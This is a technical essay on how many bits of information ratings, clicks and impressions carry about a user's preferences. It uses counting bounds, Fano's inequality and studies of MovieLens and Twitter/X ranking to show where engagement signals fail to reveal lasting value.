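| Likes the answer | copied | not copied |
| Doesn't like it | not copied | not copied |

Three of the four cases look the same in the log. If p is the chance that she likes the answer and t the chance that she is inclined to act, the chance that she liked an answer she didn't copy is

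p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

Suppose a user likes 70% of factual answers and 70% of casual replies, but is inclined to act on 80% of the factual answers and only 5% of the casual replies. When she doesn't copy a factual answer, the chance that she liked it falls from 70% to 32%, while for a casual reply it falls only to 69%. Whether she copies gives 0.48 bits of information about her opinion of a factual answer, but only 0.02 bits about her opinion of a casual reply. An agent that treated every uncopied answer as a failure would therefore wrongly learn that she dislikes casual replies.

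The log shows only the product of p and t. She would copy 3.5% of casual replies whether she liked 70% and copied 5% of those, or liked 5% and copied 70% of those. Wang and colleagues train one program to estimate p and another to estimate t from the text of the request and the answer. They prove that the training objective is unbiased if the resulting probabilities for the four cases are correct, but those probabilities are hard to get right. Their experiments also simulate the copying, using datasets in which people had given explicit scores. The method still needs to be tested on real logs, with a separate check of what users thought.

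Thumbs lessen the first problem, because a thumbs-down gives explicit negative feedback. They do little about the second, because an agent still has to guess why the user didn't rate more than 95% of the answers she received.

### What matching ratings have in common

The shared information between two ratings includes anything stable that affects both, and some of it has nothing to do with which items a user prefers. If half of the users give every film a thumbs-up and the other half give every film a thumbs-down, a table that pools all users shows 1 bit per rating because everyone is perfectly consistent, but no rating reveals which films a user prefers. Films that everybody likes also raise the shared information. In a MovieLens dataset that Sparling and Sen analysed, people agreed on a film's rating only 34% of the time, partly because tastes differ and partly because ratings are noisy,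 so that percentage doesn't show how much of the 0.423 or 0.813 bits is personal.

The method measures a stable tendency to rate an item a certain way, which fits the definition of a preference that Kluver and colleagues chose. That tendency may not match the item's lasting value. A user might give a game five stars in March and again in May, while she is playing it every night, but wish by the end of the year that she had never installed it. In the thumbs example, each rating carried 0.61 bits about the user's stable preference. If that preference matches lasting value 80% of the time, the rating carries only 0.20 bits about lasting value.

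## From bits to the number of interactions needed

Describing the user in the running example takes 83 bits, and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a film carries about 0.423 bits. Dividing the first number by the second gives 196, so an agent needs at least about 200 such ratings. This division follows from the rules introduced at the start.

### The counting bound

1. Cutting the variance of the user's 50 weights by 90% takes at least 83 bits of information about those weights, however the agent gets it.
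2. By the additivity rule, n interactions together supply at most the sum of what each supplies alone.
3. If each interaction supplies at most b bits, the total is at most n × b, and the agent can't be finished until that reaches 83.

So n ≥ 83/b, or in general

interactions needed ≥ bits needed / bits per interaction

A feed usually picks each item based on earlier clicks. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) shows that the second step still holds in this case, with the sum limiting the total, as long as each answer depends only on the user and the current item. But b then has to cover the items the agent actually picks, which may be more informative than average.

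The table applies the bound to several signals, using the bits per signal from the three previous sections. The impression figure is based on invented click rates, and the others are based on measurements.

| Signal | Bits each | 15 dimensions | 50 dimensions | 500 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs rating of a film | 0.423 | 60 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Comparison from a search click | 0.294 | 85 | 280 | 2,800 |
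| Dwell time on an opened article | 0.034 | 730 | 2,400 | 24,000 |
| Impression in a feed | 0.0034 | 7,400 | 25,000 | 250,000 |

Two hundred ratings is a lot for most people, though not for a film enthusiast. The coding assistant described earlier received about one rating for every two users over nine weeks. At that rate, collecting 200 ratings from one person would take almost 70 years.

The re-rating method gives a lower limit, so a thumb may carry more than 0.423 bits. If it carried 0.61 bits, as in the earlier calculated example, the minimum would be 136 ratings. The only version of the bound that requires no measurement is that an agent must get at least 83 yes/no answers to learn 83 bits, because each answer carries at most 1 bit.

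### How often the agent must be wrong

An agent cannot reach its target with fewer interactions than the counting bound. If it stops early, Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on its error rate.

Suppose there are M equally likely types of user, and the agent guesses which type it is serving. Let e be the chance that the guess is wrong. To find out the true type from the guess, we could first ask whether the guess is right, which resolves at most 1 bit. If it is wrong, at most log₂(M − 1) bits of uncertainty remain. Averaging over both cases,

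H(type | guess) ≤ H(e) + e × log₂(M − 1)

The uncertainty started at log₂ M, so the feedback must have removed at least (1 − e) × log₂ M − 1 bits. It can't have removed more than n × b. Rearranging gives the short form of the inequality:

e ≥ 1 − (n × b + 1) / log₂ M

For example, the simulated users who liked or disliked each of 13 text features came in 8,192 types, so identifying a user's type takes 13 bits. Twenty ratings at 0.423 bits each would supply at most 8.5 bits. Any agent would therefore name the wrong type at least 27% of the time.

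Fano's inequality can be very loose. Ten yes/no answers carry at most 10 bits, for which the short form gives an error rate of at least 15%. But ten answers can form only 1,024 patterns, so an agent can make at most 1,024 different guesses for 8,192 types and must be wrong at least seven times in eight. The inequality is more useful when there are many noisy answers. Twenty answers can form over a million patterns, far more than the number of types, so counting patterns gives no limit.

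Tastes are continuous, and an agent doesn't need to get them exactly right. *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation* (2013) extends the inequality to estimates that only have to fall within some distance of the truth. It replaces the number of types with the volume of the whole space of possible users divided by the volume of the region that counts as close enough. If a user's weights could lie anywhere in a 50-dimensional ball, and the agent has to come within 0.316 of the ball's radius, that ratio is 3.16⁵⁰, which is 83 bits again. The agent would fail to get that close at least 89% of the time after 20 thumbs ratings, and at least 48% of the time after 100.

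### Why the real number is higher

The counting bound assumes that every bit in a rating is about the user's weights. But some of those bits may instead reflect how good the film is or how generously she rates. If only half of each rating's 0.423 bits concerned her weights, the minimum number of ratings would double to about 400.

Information that identifies a user can also be useless for serving her. Singling out one person among eight billion takes only 33 bits, so an agent could have enough information to identify her long before it knew her tastes. In *The Utility and Privacy Effects of a Click*, Guerraoui, Kermarrec and Taziki calculated how much each like or dislike in a MovieLens dataset improves recommendations and how much it exposes the user. They found that 16.43% of these clicks carried a high privacy risk without improving recommendations, while 5.94% improved recommendations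 without reducing privacy. But their measure of usefulness gives higher scores to clicks that agree with the majority, so it probably undervalues clicks that reveal an unusual taste.

Even when every bit is about the weights, later answers partly repeat information from earlier ones. The size of this effect depends on how the answers arise, so quantifying it requires a model of that process.

### The shortfall in one model

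In this calculated example, the user has 50 independent weights, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Each item is a random list of 50 features, scaled so that the list has length 1 when treated as an arrow. The item's value v to her is the weighted sum of its features, and the chance that she says yes to it is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−v))

The user says yes to an average item half the time, to an item one standard deviation better 73% of the time, and to an item two standard deviations better 88% of the time.

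Before she answers, a yes and a no are equally likely, so the answer has an entropy of 1 bit. If the agent knew each item's exact value to her, the answers would still have an average entropy of 0.865 bits. Each answer therefore carries about 0.135 bits, and the counting bound is 83/0.135, or about 615 answers.

We can estimate how many answers the agent needs using Fisher information. The information from each answer adds to the agent's precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. In this model, an answer adds P(yes) × P(no), which averages 0.207. Random items spread this evenly over the 50 dimensions, so each dimension's precision grows by about 0.0041 per answer. To cut the variance by 90%, each dimension's precision has to rise from 1 to 10. That takes 9/0.0041, or about 2,200 answers, which is 3.5 times the counting bound.

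| Answers | Sum of separate bits | Approximate bits learned | Cut in variance | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 12 | 29% | 68% |
| 615 | 83 | 46 | 72% | 82% |
| 2,200 | 297 | 83 | 90% | 90% |
| 24,000 | 3,240 | 166 | 99% | 97% |

The first hundred answers hardly overlap in what they reveal about the user. By the 2,200th, an answer adds only about 0.015 bits, around a tenth of what the first one added. The user's answers are as noisy as before, but by then the agent can predict fairly well how likely she is to say yes, so most of what it can't predict is noise.

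This slowdown is typical of information an agent collects passively, without choosing what to ask. With noisy answers, the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many answers. Halving the error in every dimension is worth one bit per dimension, or d bits in all. Once n is large, the information therefore grows like

(d/2) × log₂ n

With 50 dimensions, doubling the number of logged answers adds about 25 bits, whether from 2,000 to 4,000 or from 200,000 to 400,000.

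How far the counting bound falls short depends mainly on how precise the agent's estimate must be. If each signal is weak and R is the original variance divided by the target variance, the number of interactions needed is about (R − 1)/ln R times the counting bound. The multiplier is 3.9 for a 90% cut in variance and 21.5 for a 99% cut. The counting bound is therefore a decent guide when the agent needs only a rough picture of someone, but it becomes a poor one as the required detail increases.

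Even 2,200 is a minimum for this model. A Bayesian version of the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard result in statistics, implies that no method of analysing the answers can do better on average when items arrive at random. An agent that also has to learn the items' features, or how noisy its user is, will need more.

### Choosing questions in the light of earlier answers

An optician finds the right lens among a huge number of possible prescriptions by asking "better or worse?" a few times, choosing each question based on the answers so far. Jamieson and Nowak (2011) use this example in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* and work out how many comparisons such a strategy can save in ranking n items.

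They treat each item as a point in a d-dimensional space. The user has an ideal point somewhere in the same space, and she prefers whichever of two items is nearer to it. This allows roughly n^(2d)/(2^d × d!) different rankings, so for large n, identifying one takes about 2d log₂ n bits. For 1,000 films in four dimensions, the fuller formula gives 71 bits. (The earlier figure of 55 bits was for weighted sums, which allow fewer rankings.)

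There are 499,500 pairs among 1,000 films. If the agent asked about all of them, each answer would carry an average of 0.00014 bits, because almost every answer would follow from the others. But an agent that picks pairs at random is unlikely to pick the few that determine the ranking. By Jamieson and Nowak's formula, it would have to ask about at least 84% of the pairs, or about 420,000, to have an even chance of learning the full ranking.

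Their algorithm adds items one at a time in random order. The user compares a new item with an earlier one only if previous answers don't already imply the result. Once k items are in place, the chance that a given comparison is still needed falls roughly in proportion to 1/k², so the expected number of questions is at most a constant times d log n. In simulations with 100 items and up to 100 dimensions, the algorithm never needed more than twice the theoretical minimum. If the same held for the 1,000 films, about 140 questions would be enough.

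The gap between 140 and 420,000 somewhat overstates the disadvantage of random questions, because it assumes the agent needs the exact order of all the films, including near-ties. For an approximate ranking, an agent could pick 50 films at random and ask about every pair among them, which takes 1,225 questions. Jamieson and Nowak's results imply that it would then misorder a share of all film pairs on the order of d/50², which is well under 1% here unless the constant factor is large.

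The savings also depend on three conditions:

- The system already knows where every item lies in the space.
- The user's answers always agree with her ideal point.
- The count is an average over equally likely rankings. With some unlucky arrangements, even in two dimensions, the agent needs almost as many questions as there are items.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. If a user's errors are independent, the agent can repeat a question and take the majority answer. The number of repeats needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2p)², where p is the error rate. That factor is about 1 when answers are almost always right, 2.6 at the 80.8% accuracy of search clicks, and 25 at 60% accuracy. But one person asked the same question twice may make the same mistake twice, which Jamieson and Nowak consider the natural assumption for a single human. In that case, no number of repeats will recover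 the exact ranking.

To compare two items, their version for persistent errors asks about other items that may lie between them and counts the answers as votes. They tested it on human judgments of how similar 100 audio signals were. In two dimensions, it used answers on about 14.5% of the pairs, or roughly 700 questions, for a ranking that contains only about 24 bits. It still got 31% of the pairs wrong. A two-dimensional map fitted to all of the judgments got 23% wrong, so most of the errors came from the map or the noise rather than from asking too few questions.

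Some adaptive methods do come close to the counting bound despite noise. In Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe (2017), in *A General Framework for Robust Interactive Learning*, the system proposes a complete answer, such as a ranking, and the user either accepts it or corrects one mistake. If there are N candidates and each response is right with probability p, the system needs about

log₂ N / (1 − H(p))

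proposals, plus terms that matter less as N grows. With 83 bits' worth of candidates and responses that are right 80.8% of the time, that is about 280, the same as the counting bound for search clicks.

The guarantee requires a network of candidates in which every correct response lies on a shortest path from the proposal to the truth. For rankings, such a network exists if the user may only point out two neighbouring items in the wrong order, but not if she may swap any two items. Each response must also have the same chance of being right regardless of her earlier mistakes, an assumption that persistent errors violate.

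### When only a few preferences matter

Most features in a catalogue may be irrelevant to a particular user. Suppose a catalogue has 500 features and she cares about only 10. Identifying which 10 takes 68 bits, and cutting the variance of their weights by 90% takes another 17. The total is about 85 bits, close to the figure in the running example and far below the 830 bits needed for a user who cares about all 500.

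One-bit compressed sensing is the branch of mathematics concerned with recovering such a user's weights from yes/no answers. Plan and Vershynin (2012), in *Robust 1-bit compressed sensing and sparse logistic regression*, prove that if s of n weights matter, the number of answers needed for an accurate estimate grows like s log(n/s). The result covers answers that follow the logistic rule above, and it holds even if each answer is wrong nearly half the time, though the constant gets larger. For a user who cares about 10 of a catalogue's 500 features, doubling the catalogue's features to 1,000 adds 18% to the number of answers needed, while doubling the number she cares about to 20 adds 65%.

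Estimating a user's weights well enough to predict her choices is easier than identifying exactly which features she cares about. *Support Recovery in One-bit Compressed Sensing with Near-Optimal Measurements and Sublinear Time* (2025) cites methods for identifying the exact features in which the number of answers needed grows with the square or the cube of the number of relevant features, multiplied by logarithmic terms. An agent that has to explain what its user cares about may therefore need much more data than one that only has to choose for her.

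These results usually assume that items vary smoothly in every direction, like random draws from bell curves, but real features often don't. *One-bit compressed sensing by linear programming* (2011) gives a simple counterexample. Suppose each film scores +1 or −1 for being a comedy or not, and +1 or −1 for having subtitles or not. Two users both give comedy a weight of 1, but one ignores subtitles and the other gives them a weight of ½. Comedy always outweighs subtitles for the second user, so both users give the same answer about every film, however many they see.

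Noise would help here. If both users followed the logistic rule, the first would say yes to a comedy without subtitles 73% of the time and the second 62%, so we could tell them apart with a long enough log.

### How much adaptive questions help with a noisy user

Suppose an agent wants to know the most a user would pay for a meal, somewhere between £0 and £100, and can only ask whether she would pay a given price. If it halves the remaining range each time and she answers reliably, ten questions narrow her limit to a range of about 10p. Ten questions at random prices leave a range of about £17 on average, because most of the later prices fall outside the remaining range.

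*Exponential decay of reconstruction error from binary measurements of sparse signals* (Baraniuk, Foucart and colleagues, 2014) proves a similar result for many weights at once. When the questions don't depend on earlier answers, the error can't fall faster than 1/λ, where λ is the number of answers divided by s log(n/s), n is the number of weights and s is how many of them are nonzero. If the agent adjusts the threshold for a yes after each batch of answers, the error can fall exponentially with λ. It stops falling once it is about as large as the noise in the user's judgments.

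That limit is severe in the 50-weight model. Each answer increases the agent's precision by P(yes) × P(no), which is 0.207 for a random item and can't exceed 0.25. So even with perfectly chosen items, the agent would need at least 1,800 answers instead of 2,200, a saving of at most 17%. If the items differed twice as sharply in value while the noise stayed the same, the agent would need about 750 answers with random items and at least 450 with ideal ones, a saving of up to 40%. Choosing items well therefore helps most when the user rarely contradicts herself. When her answers are noisy, it helps more to find questions she can answer clearly, which a later section covers.

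### How fast real recommenders learn

Real systems can become useful much sooner than you would expect from these numbers. In *Evaluating Recommender Behavior For New Users*, Kluver and Konstan (2014) took MovieLens users with at least 20 ratings, hid all but 1 to 19 of each user's ratings, and used three common algorithms to predict the hidden ones. They compared the predictions with a baseline that uses each film's average rating, adjusted for how generously the user rates.

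| Algorithm | Ratings needed to beat the adjusted average |
|---|---|
| SVD, a form of matrix factorization | 4 |
| UserUser, which finds users with similar ratings | 9 |
| ItemItem, which finds films with similar ratings | more than 19 |

Four ratings probably carry about 3 bits, at the 0.8 bits per rating measured for the finer scales. This is consistent with the 83-bit estimate, because beating an average takes only a small improvement across many users. The system has also learned from other people which differences in taste matter most, so it can use those few bits on the main ones.

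The comparison also shows how much information an algorithm can fail to use. All three algorithms received the same ratings, but SVD gained from four, while ItemItem was still behind at 19. The counting bound applies to the best possible algorithm, so an agent that learns slowly may benefit more from a better algorithm than from more data.

SVD did well early on with fairly little personalization. According to GroupLens, its recommendations were the least personalized of the three, whereas UserUser tended to suggest films so obscure that the researchers couldn't tell whether users would like them. The adjusted average was also surprisingly accurate, although all it learns about a user is how generously she rates. That raises or lowers all her predicted ratings equally, so it can't help to choose a film. Part of what the first few ratings reveal is therefore no use for recommendations. Since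 everyone in the data had rated at least 20 films, the results may not hold for people who give up after rating three.

### How many Likes it takes to know someone

The best-known evidence that small signals add up comes from personality research. In *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015) predicted 86,220 volunteers' results on a 100-item personality questionnaire from the Facebook pages they had liked. The predictions correlated with the volunteers' own answers at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for judgments by their Facebook friends.

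The model needed about 10 Likes to outperform a work colleague, 70 for a friend or housemate, 150 for a family member and 300 for a spouse. The average person in the study had about 227. According to the University of Cambridge, only a spouse could rival the model when it had enough Likes.

In bits, this is very little information about a person. If predictions and answers both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.56 corresponds to ½ log₂(1/(1 − 0.56²)) = 0.27 bits per trait. The questionnaire measures five broad traits, such as extraversion. If these are unrelated and equally predictable, an average person's Likes carry about 1.4 bits about all five, or 0.006 bits per Like, while a friend's judgment carries about 1 bit.

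Cutting the variance of the five traits by 90% would take 8.3 bits. The average set of Likes cuts it by 31%. If more Likes kept adding precision at the same rate, a 90% cut would take about 4,500 Likes, or 20 times the average number. It would probably take more, because people like many similar pages.

*Toward Psychoinformatics* describes an earlier study of over 58,000 Facebook users that found weaker links. The correlations between predicted and measured personality were 0.29 to 0.43, equivalent to 0.06 to 0.15 bits per trait.

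The questionnaire may understate what Likes reveal. Youyou and colleagues examined outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health, and for some outcomes their predictions were more accurate than the volunteers' own questionnaire scores. Likes therefore seem to contain some information about people's lives that a self-description misses, but having that information isn't the same as knowing what would be good for them. A model could match a spouse's assessment of how sociable someone is without showing whether that person would rather be left alone tonight.

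### Does enough volume make up for weak signals?

One objection is that platforms don't need informative signals because they have so many weak ones. If an impression carries 0.0034 bits, the platform can just log 25,000 impressions.

A heavy user can produce enough impressions. Someone who scrolls past 300 items a day produces 25,000 in under three months. With the multiplier of 3.9 for overlap between weak signals, cutting variance by 90% takes about 96,000 impressions, or about 11 months at the same rate. A video or news app with loyal users could plausibly collect this many.

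But even a large log may contain little information about each user. The industrial click log described earlier has about 100 million impressions from about 700,000 users, an average of 143 each. At 0.0034 bits per impression, that is about half a bit per user. Other users' impressions can improve the agent's prior, as other people's data did in the 50-dimension example, but they don't reveal how a particular user differs from that prior.

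Her tastes also have to stay the same while the log grows. If they change so much that only the last three months are relevant, she supplies about 27,000 useful impressions however long she stays. That is enough to pass the counting bound, but it cuts the variance by only about 72%. More impressions per month would cut it further.

More interactions help most when the items vary along every dimension the agent needs to learn and the errors are independent. If a feed shows a user mostly football, a million impressions may not reveal what music she likes.

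Mistakes in how the agent interprets signals also matter more when the signals are weak. In the example that gave 0.0034 bits, the user clicked on 6% of the items she would value and 3% of the rest. A misleading thumbnail that doubles the click rate would raise it as much as her valuing the item does. If the agent doesn't account for thumbnails, a bigger log will make it more certain that she values the items with the most misleading thumbnails.

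## What more clicks of the same kind cannot reveal

An agent may remain ignorant about its user because it has seen too few interactions, or because the interactions don't depend on what it is trying to learn. More interactions of the same kind will help only in the first case. The counting bound gives a finite number in both cases, so we can't use it to distinguish them.

### What a perfect reading of appeal leaves out

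In this calculated example, the user has two weights in each of 50 dimensions, one for immediate appeal and one for lasting value. Both follow bell curves with variance 1, and the two weights in a dimension have a correlation of 0.5. Her clicks depend on the appeal weights and on noise, but on nothing else about her.

With unlimited clicks on varied items, the agent learns the appeal weights exactly. Its best estimate of each value weight is then half the matching appeal weight, which leaves a variance of 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. In bits per dimension,

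I(value; appeal) = ½ log₂(1/(1 − 0.5²)) = 0.21

The clicks provide 10.4 bits in total across the 50 dimensions, and the target was 83 bits. By the data-processing inequality, no analysis of these clicks can extract more than 10.4 bits.

Most of those 10 bits arrive fairly early. The table uses the logistic model from the previous section, but her answers now depend on appeal.

| Answers | Cut in variance, appeal | Cut in variance, lasting value | Bits about lasting value | Pairs ordered correctly by lasting value |
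|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29% | 7% | 2.7 | 59% |
| 615 | 72% | 18% | 7.2 | 64% |
| 2,200 | 90% | 22.5% | 9.2 | 66% |
| 24,000 | 99% | 24.8% | 10.3 | 67% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 25% | 10.4 | 67% |

The agent never gets the 83 bits it needs about her value weights, however many answers she gives. The first answer provides about 0.033 bits. Dividing 83 by that figure gives an estimate of at least 2,500 answers, which wrongly suggests that the total is achievable.

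The ceiling depends heavily on the correlation.

| Correlation of appeal and value | Largest cut in variance | Most bits, 50 dimensions | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 3.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 10.4 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 24 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 37 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 60 | 86% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 84 | 90% |

A correlation of 0.9 would be remarkably high for two different things about a person, and it still isn't enough for the 90% target.

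Clicks are still useful when the ceiling is low. If the agent picks the most appealing of 1,000 items for her, that item's appeal is about 3.2 standard deviations above average. If the correlation between appeal and lasting value is 0.5, the item's lasting value is about 1.6 standard deviations above average, which is half of what a perfect agent could achieve and far better than a random pick.

A worse problem is that the clicks don't reveal the correlation between appeal and value weights. A user whose weights match perfectly and a user whose weights are unrelated can leave the same log, so the agent needs outside evidence even to estimate how much it is missing. If the correlation is 0.5 and the agent assumes that appeal is value, its average squared error per dimension is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1, the same as if it ignored the user's clicks and treated her as average. At any lower correlation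 it would do worse. Correcting for a correlation of 0.5 means halving every weight, which leaves the ranking of items unchanged. But without that correction the agent would overrate the items at the top, which matters when the alternative is to close the app.

Lasting value may also affect clicks directly, since people learn to avoid things they have regretted. This would raise the correlation between value and whatever drives the clicks. But the agent still couldn't work out appeal and value separately, because the clicks would reveal only one number per dimension, a blend of the two.

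### When longer sessions mislead

The potato-chip model of Kleinberg and colleagues shows how this kind of ignorance can arise from ordinary behaviour. Four numbers describe a user's visit:

- v is the average value of an item to her reflective side (system 2), as long as she still wants more.
- W is what the time spent on one item would be worth to her elsewhere.
- q, the span, is the chance after each item that she still wants more.
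- p, the moreishness, is the chance that an item appeals to her impulsive side (system 1) and so keeps her from leaving.

A visit has two phases. In the first, she wants to be there and gains v − W per item, for 1/(1 − q) items on average. In the second, she has had enough but impulse keeps her going, and she loses W per item, for p/(1 − p) items on average. So

average utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

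average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the first expression is negative, she foresees it and doesn't visit.

The platform sees only how long she stays. Suppose v is 3 and W is 1, and compare two feeds (the numbers are this reference's own):

| | Span q | Moreishness p | Average items per visit | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feed | 0.875 | 0.75 | 11 | 13 |
| Second feed | 0.75 | 0.875 | 11 | 1 |

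Any given session length is exactly as likely on one feed as on the other, because the length of a visit is the sum of two waiting times, one governed by q and one by p, and swapping q and p doesn't change the distribution of the sum. Even a billion sessions wouldn't distinguish a feed worth 13 units to her from one barely worth opening. Session length also doesn't depend on the value v, so once she has decided to visit, an item worth 3 and an item worth 30 produce the same log.

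More detailed logs could resolve part of this ambiguity. If a user never leaves straight after certain items, for example, the platform might work out which items appeal to impulse. The model is also very simple, with items drawn independently and a user who predicts her own behaviour correctly. But the basic ambiguity resembles that of one-click search visits, which can mean that the user was satisfied or gave up.

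Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform aims to make its users happy, so advertising revenue does not cause the failure in their model. The same failure would affect an independent helper, such as their example of a browser plug-in that reorders a platform's content for its user. If the plug-in has only her activity to go on, it too will end up favouring whatever keeps her on the platform.

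Engagement is still sometimes a good guide. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content that maximizes engagement is worse for the user than the best available content, it must be more moreish, or have a longer span and a lower value per item, or both. Their example of a longer span with a lower value per item is a series of instructional videos where one short video would have done.

They also prove a reassuring converse. Suppose no content has a moreishness above α, and every kind of content has a value within β of some figure v₀. Then maximizing engagement costs the user at most

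2β × (average session length under the best content) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

With α and β both 0.1, v₀ at 3 and sessions of five items, the loss is at most 1.3 units out of roughly 10. If α rises to 0.5, the bound rises to 4.1. So engagement is probably a more reliable signal for an agent that recommends reference articles than for one that recommends short videos, but confirming that an agent's content keeps the loss small requires evidence from outside the log.

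In intermediate cases, engagement is a good guide up to a point. Suppose more moreish content is also more enjoyable, with v = 3 + 2p, while q stays at 0.8 and W at 1. As the platform raises p from zero, sessions lengthen from 5 items to about 7 and the user's utility grows from 10 to almost 15. After that, sessions keep lengthening but her utility falls, until it reaches zero at about 24 items and she quits. A platform that tested only the early increases in p would correctly find that longer sessions made users happier.

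### What Twitter users said they wanted

If engagement matched considered preference, a feed that predicts engagement well should also show people more of what they say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this on Twitter, before it became X, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*.

In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and hid them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order. They judged the emotions in each tweet and their own reactions to it, and said whether they wanted to see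 tweets like it on Twitter. For political tweets, they also judged the tweet's leaning and its hostility to the other side.

The comparison with recent tweets accounts for whom people choose to follow. It can't show by itself which tweets they want, because someone might follow a calm account and an angry one and prefer the angry one, so the researchers also asked about each tweet.

Their preprint, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), gives these differences between the engagement-based timeline and the recent tweets, in standard deviations:

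| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anxiety expressed in tweets | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed in tweets | +0.22 |
| Readers' feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |

The researchers registered their analysis in advance. They tested 26 outcomes, and every result that was significant at the usual 5% level remained significant after a much stricter correction for the number of tests. The pattern was similar when GPT-4, rather than the readers, judged the tweets.

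Participants did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking had selected. Yet earlier randomized experiments had found that the ranking increased the time people spent on Twitter, which was the company's own measure of success. At least for political tweets, training on a vast amount of engagement had not enabled the system to select what people said they wanted to see.

These are average differences between two timelines, so they don't give the correlation between appeal and value needed to calculate the ceiling. Twitter also ranks tweets by predicted engagement, so some of the gap could come from poor predictions rather than from a conflict within users. The effect on anger is large enough that poor predictions are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

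More recent evidence suggests that the gap depends on the kind of engagement. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. They compared each person's answers to a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, with the values expressed in posts. The values in posts from accounts people followed correlated moderately with their own, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values that X's ranking promoted among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with the users' own.

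| Engagement | Match with own values, Democrats | Match with own values, Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replies | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People often reply to posts because they object to them. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but according to documentation Twitter published in 2023, the ranking could weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a loop: users argue with posts they dislike, and the ranking shows them more of them. They haven't tested that explanation causally, and the engagement figures come from only 961 actions by 149 people. A repeat of the study found a similar mismatch for Democrats (−0.20) but a slight match for Republicans (0.04).

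None of these correlations is the one in the ceiling example. As a rough guide, if reposts by Democrats had a correlation of 0.41 with lasting value, even unlimited reposts would reduce the variance of lasting value by only 17%.

### Are stated preferences any better?

One reply is that survey answers are poor evidence of welfare too. Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say because, as Milli and colleagues explain, stated preferences may not predict behaviour and people may give the answers they think a researcher wants. Someone who enjoys political fights might well say she doesn't want to see them.

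In an exploratory analysis from the same study, the researchers built a third timeline from the tweets each participant said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-based timeline, but it may also reinforce the views people already hold. Whether that is good for them depends on what welfare includes. A user may be happier in a feed that matches her views but worse informed, and asking whether she wants more tweets like this one won't reveal that.

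This reply is correct, but it doesn't make clicks more informative. If stated preferences had a correlation of 0.7 with lasting value, even unlimited survey answers would leave 51% of its variance unexplained. Surveys would then have a limit too, though a higher one than clicks. The Twitter result requires only that people's answers contain some information about their interests that their engagement doesn't, which is a weaker claim than that surveys measure welfare. It would be strange if the answers contained no such information.

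### Does an error floor survive many signals?

Cao (2025) argues more generally, in the preprint *The Alignment Bottleneck*, that when AI systems learn from human feedback, more labels alone can't push their errors below a certain floor. If this applied to a helper agent and one user, most of the calculations in the previous section would be irrelevant.

Cao treats feedback as a signal that passes through two stages. What a person truly wants, U, shapes an internal judgment, H, which in turn shapes the feedback, Y. Each stage can pass on only a limited number of bits, and the capacity C is the smaller of the two limits, averaged over contexts. Suppose there are M equally likely things the person might want. The right action for each has a loss of at most ε, and any action that belongs to a different one has a loss of at least ε + Δ. Then, in bits,

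average loss ≥ (ε + Δ) × (1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M)

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. This is Fano's inequality again, with a loss attached. The number of labels doesn't appear in it, and Cao concludes that the floor is independent of the size of the dataset.

For example, the simulated users like or dislike each of 13 features, which makes 8,192 types, or 13 bits. If the agent asks about one feature at a time and each answer is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, an answer carries 0.28 bits. If the loss is 1 for naming the wrong type and 0 for naming the right one, the expected loss after one answer is at least 1 − 1.28/13, or 90%.

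That is correct for an agent that sees one answer. But if the agent asks the same user about each feature 25 times (325 questions in total) and takes the majority answer, it will be wrong about a given feature about 0.04% of the time and about her type less than 0.5% of the time. The floor disappears because n independent answers can carry up to n × C bits about the same target. With n × C in place of C, the formula gives a floor of zero from the 44th answer on.

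Cao's proof doesn't contradict this. In that setup, the learner chooses its action from a single piece of feedback, and every sample in the dataset has a new target. The labels can teach the learner how to read feedback in general, but it must then serve a new target after seeing only one response. The floor holds under those conditions, but the proof doesn't show that it also applies to one person's many signals about the same fixed tastes.

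The floor on the loss can also be very low even for one response. Cao describes a construction for rankings in which the loss is the share of pairs in the wrong order, and two candidate rankings may differ in only one pair of items. With 1,000 films there are 499,500 pairs, so the floor this construction guarantees is at most about 0.0002%. A set of rankings that differ more from each other would give a more useful floor.

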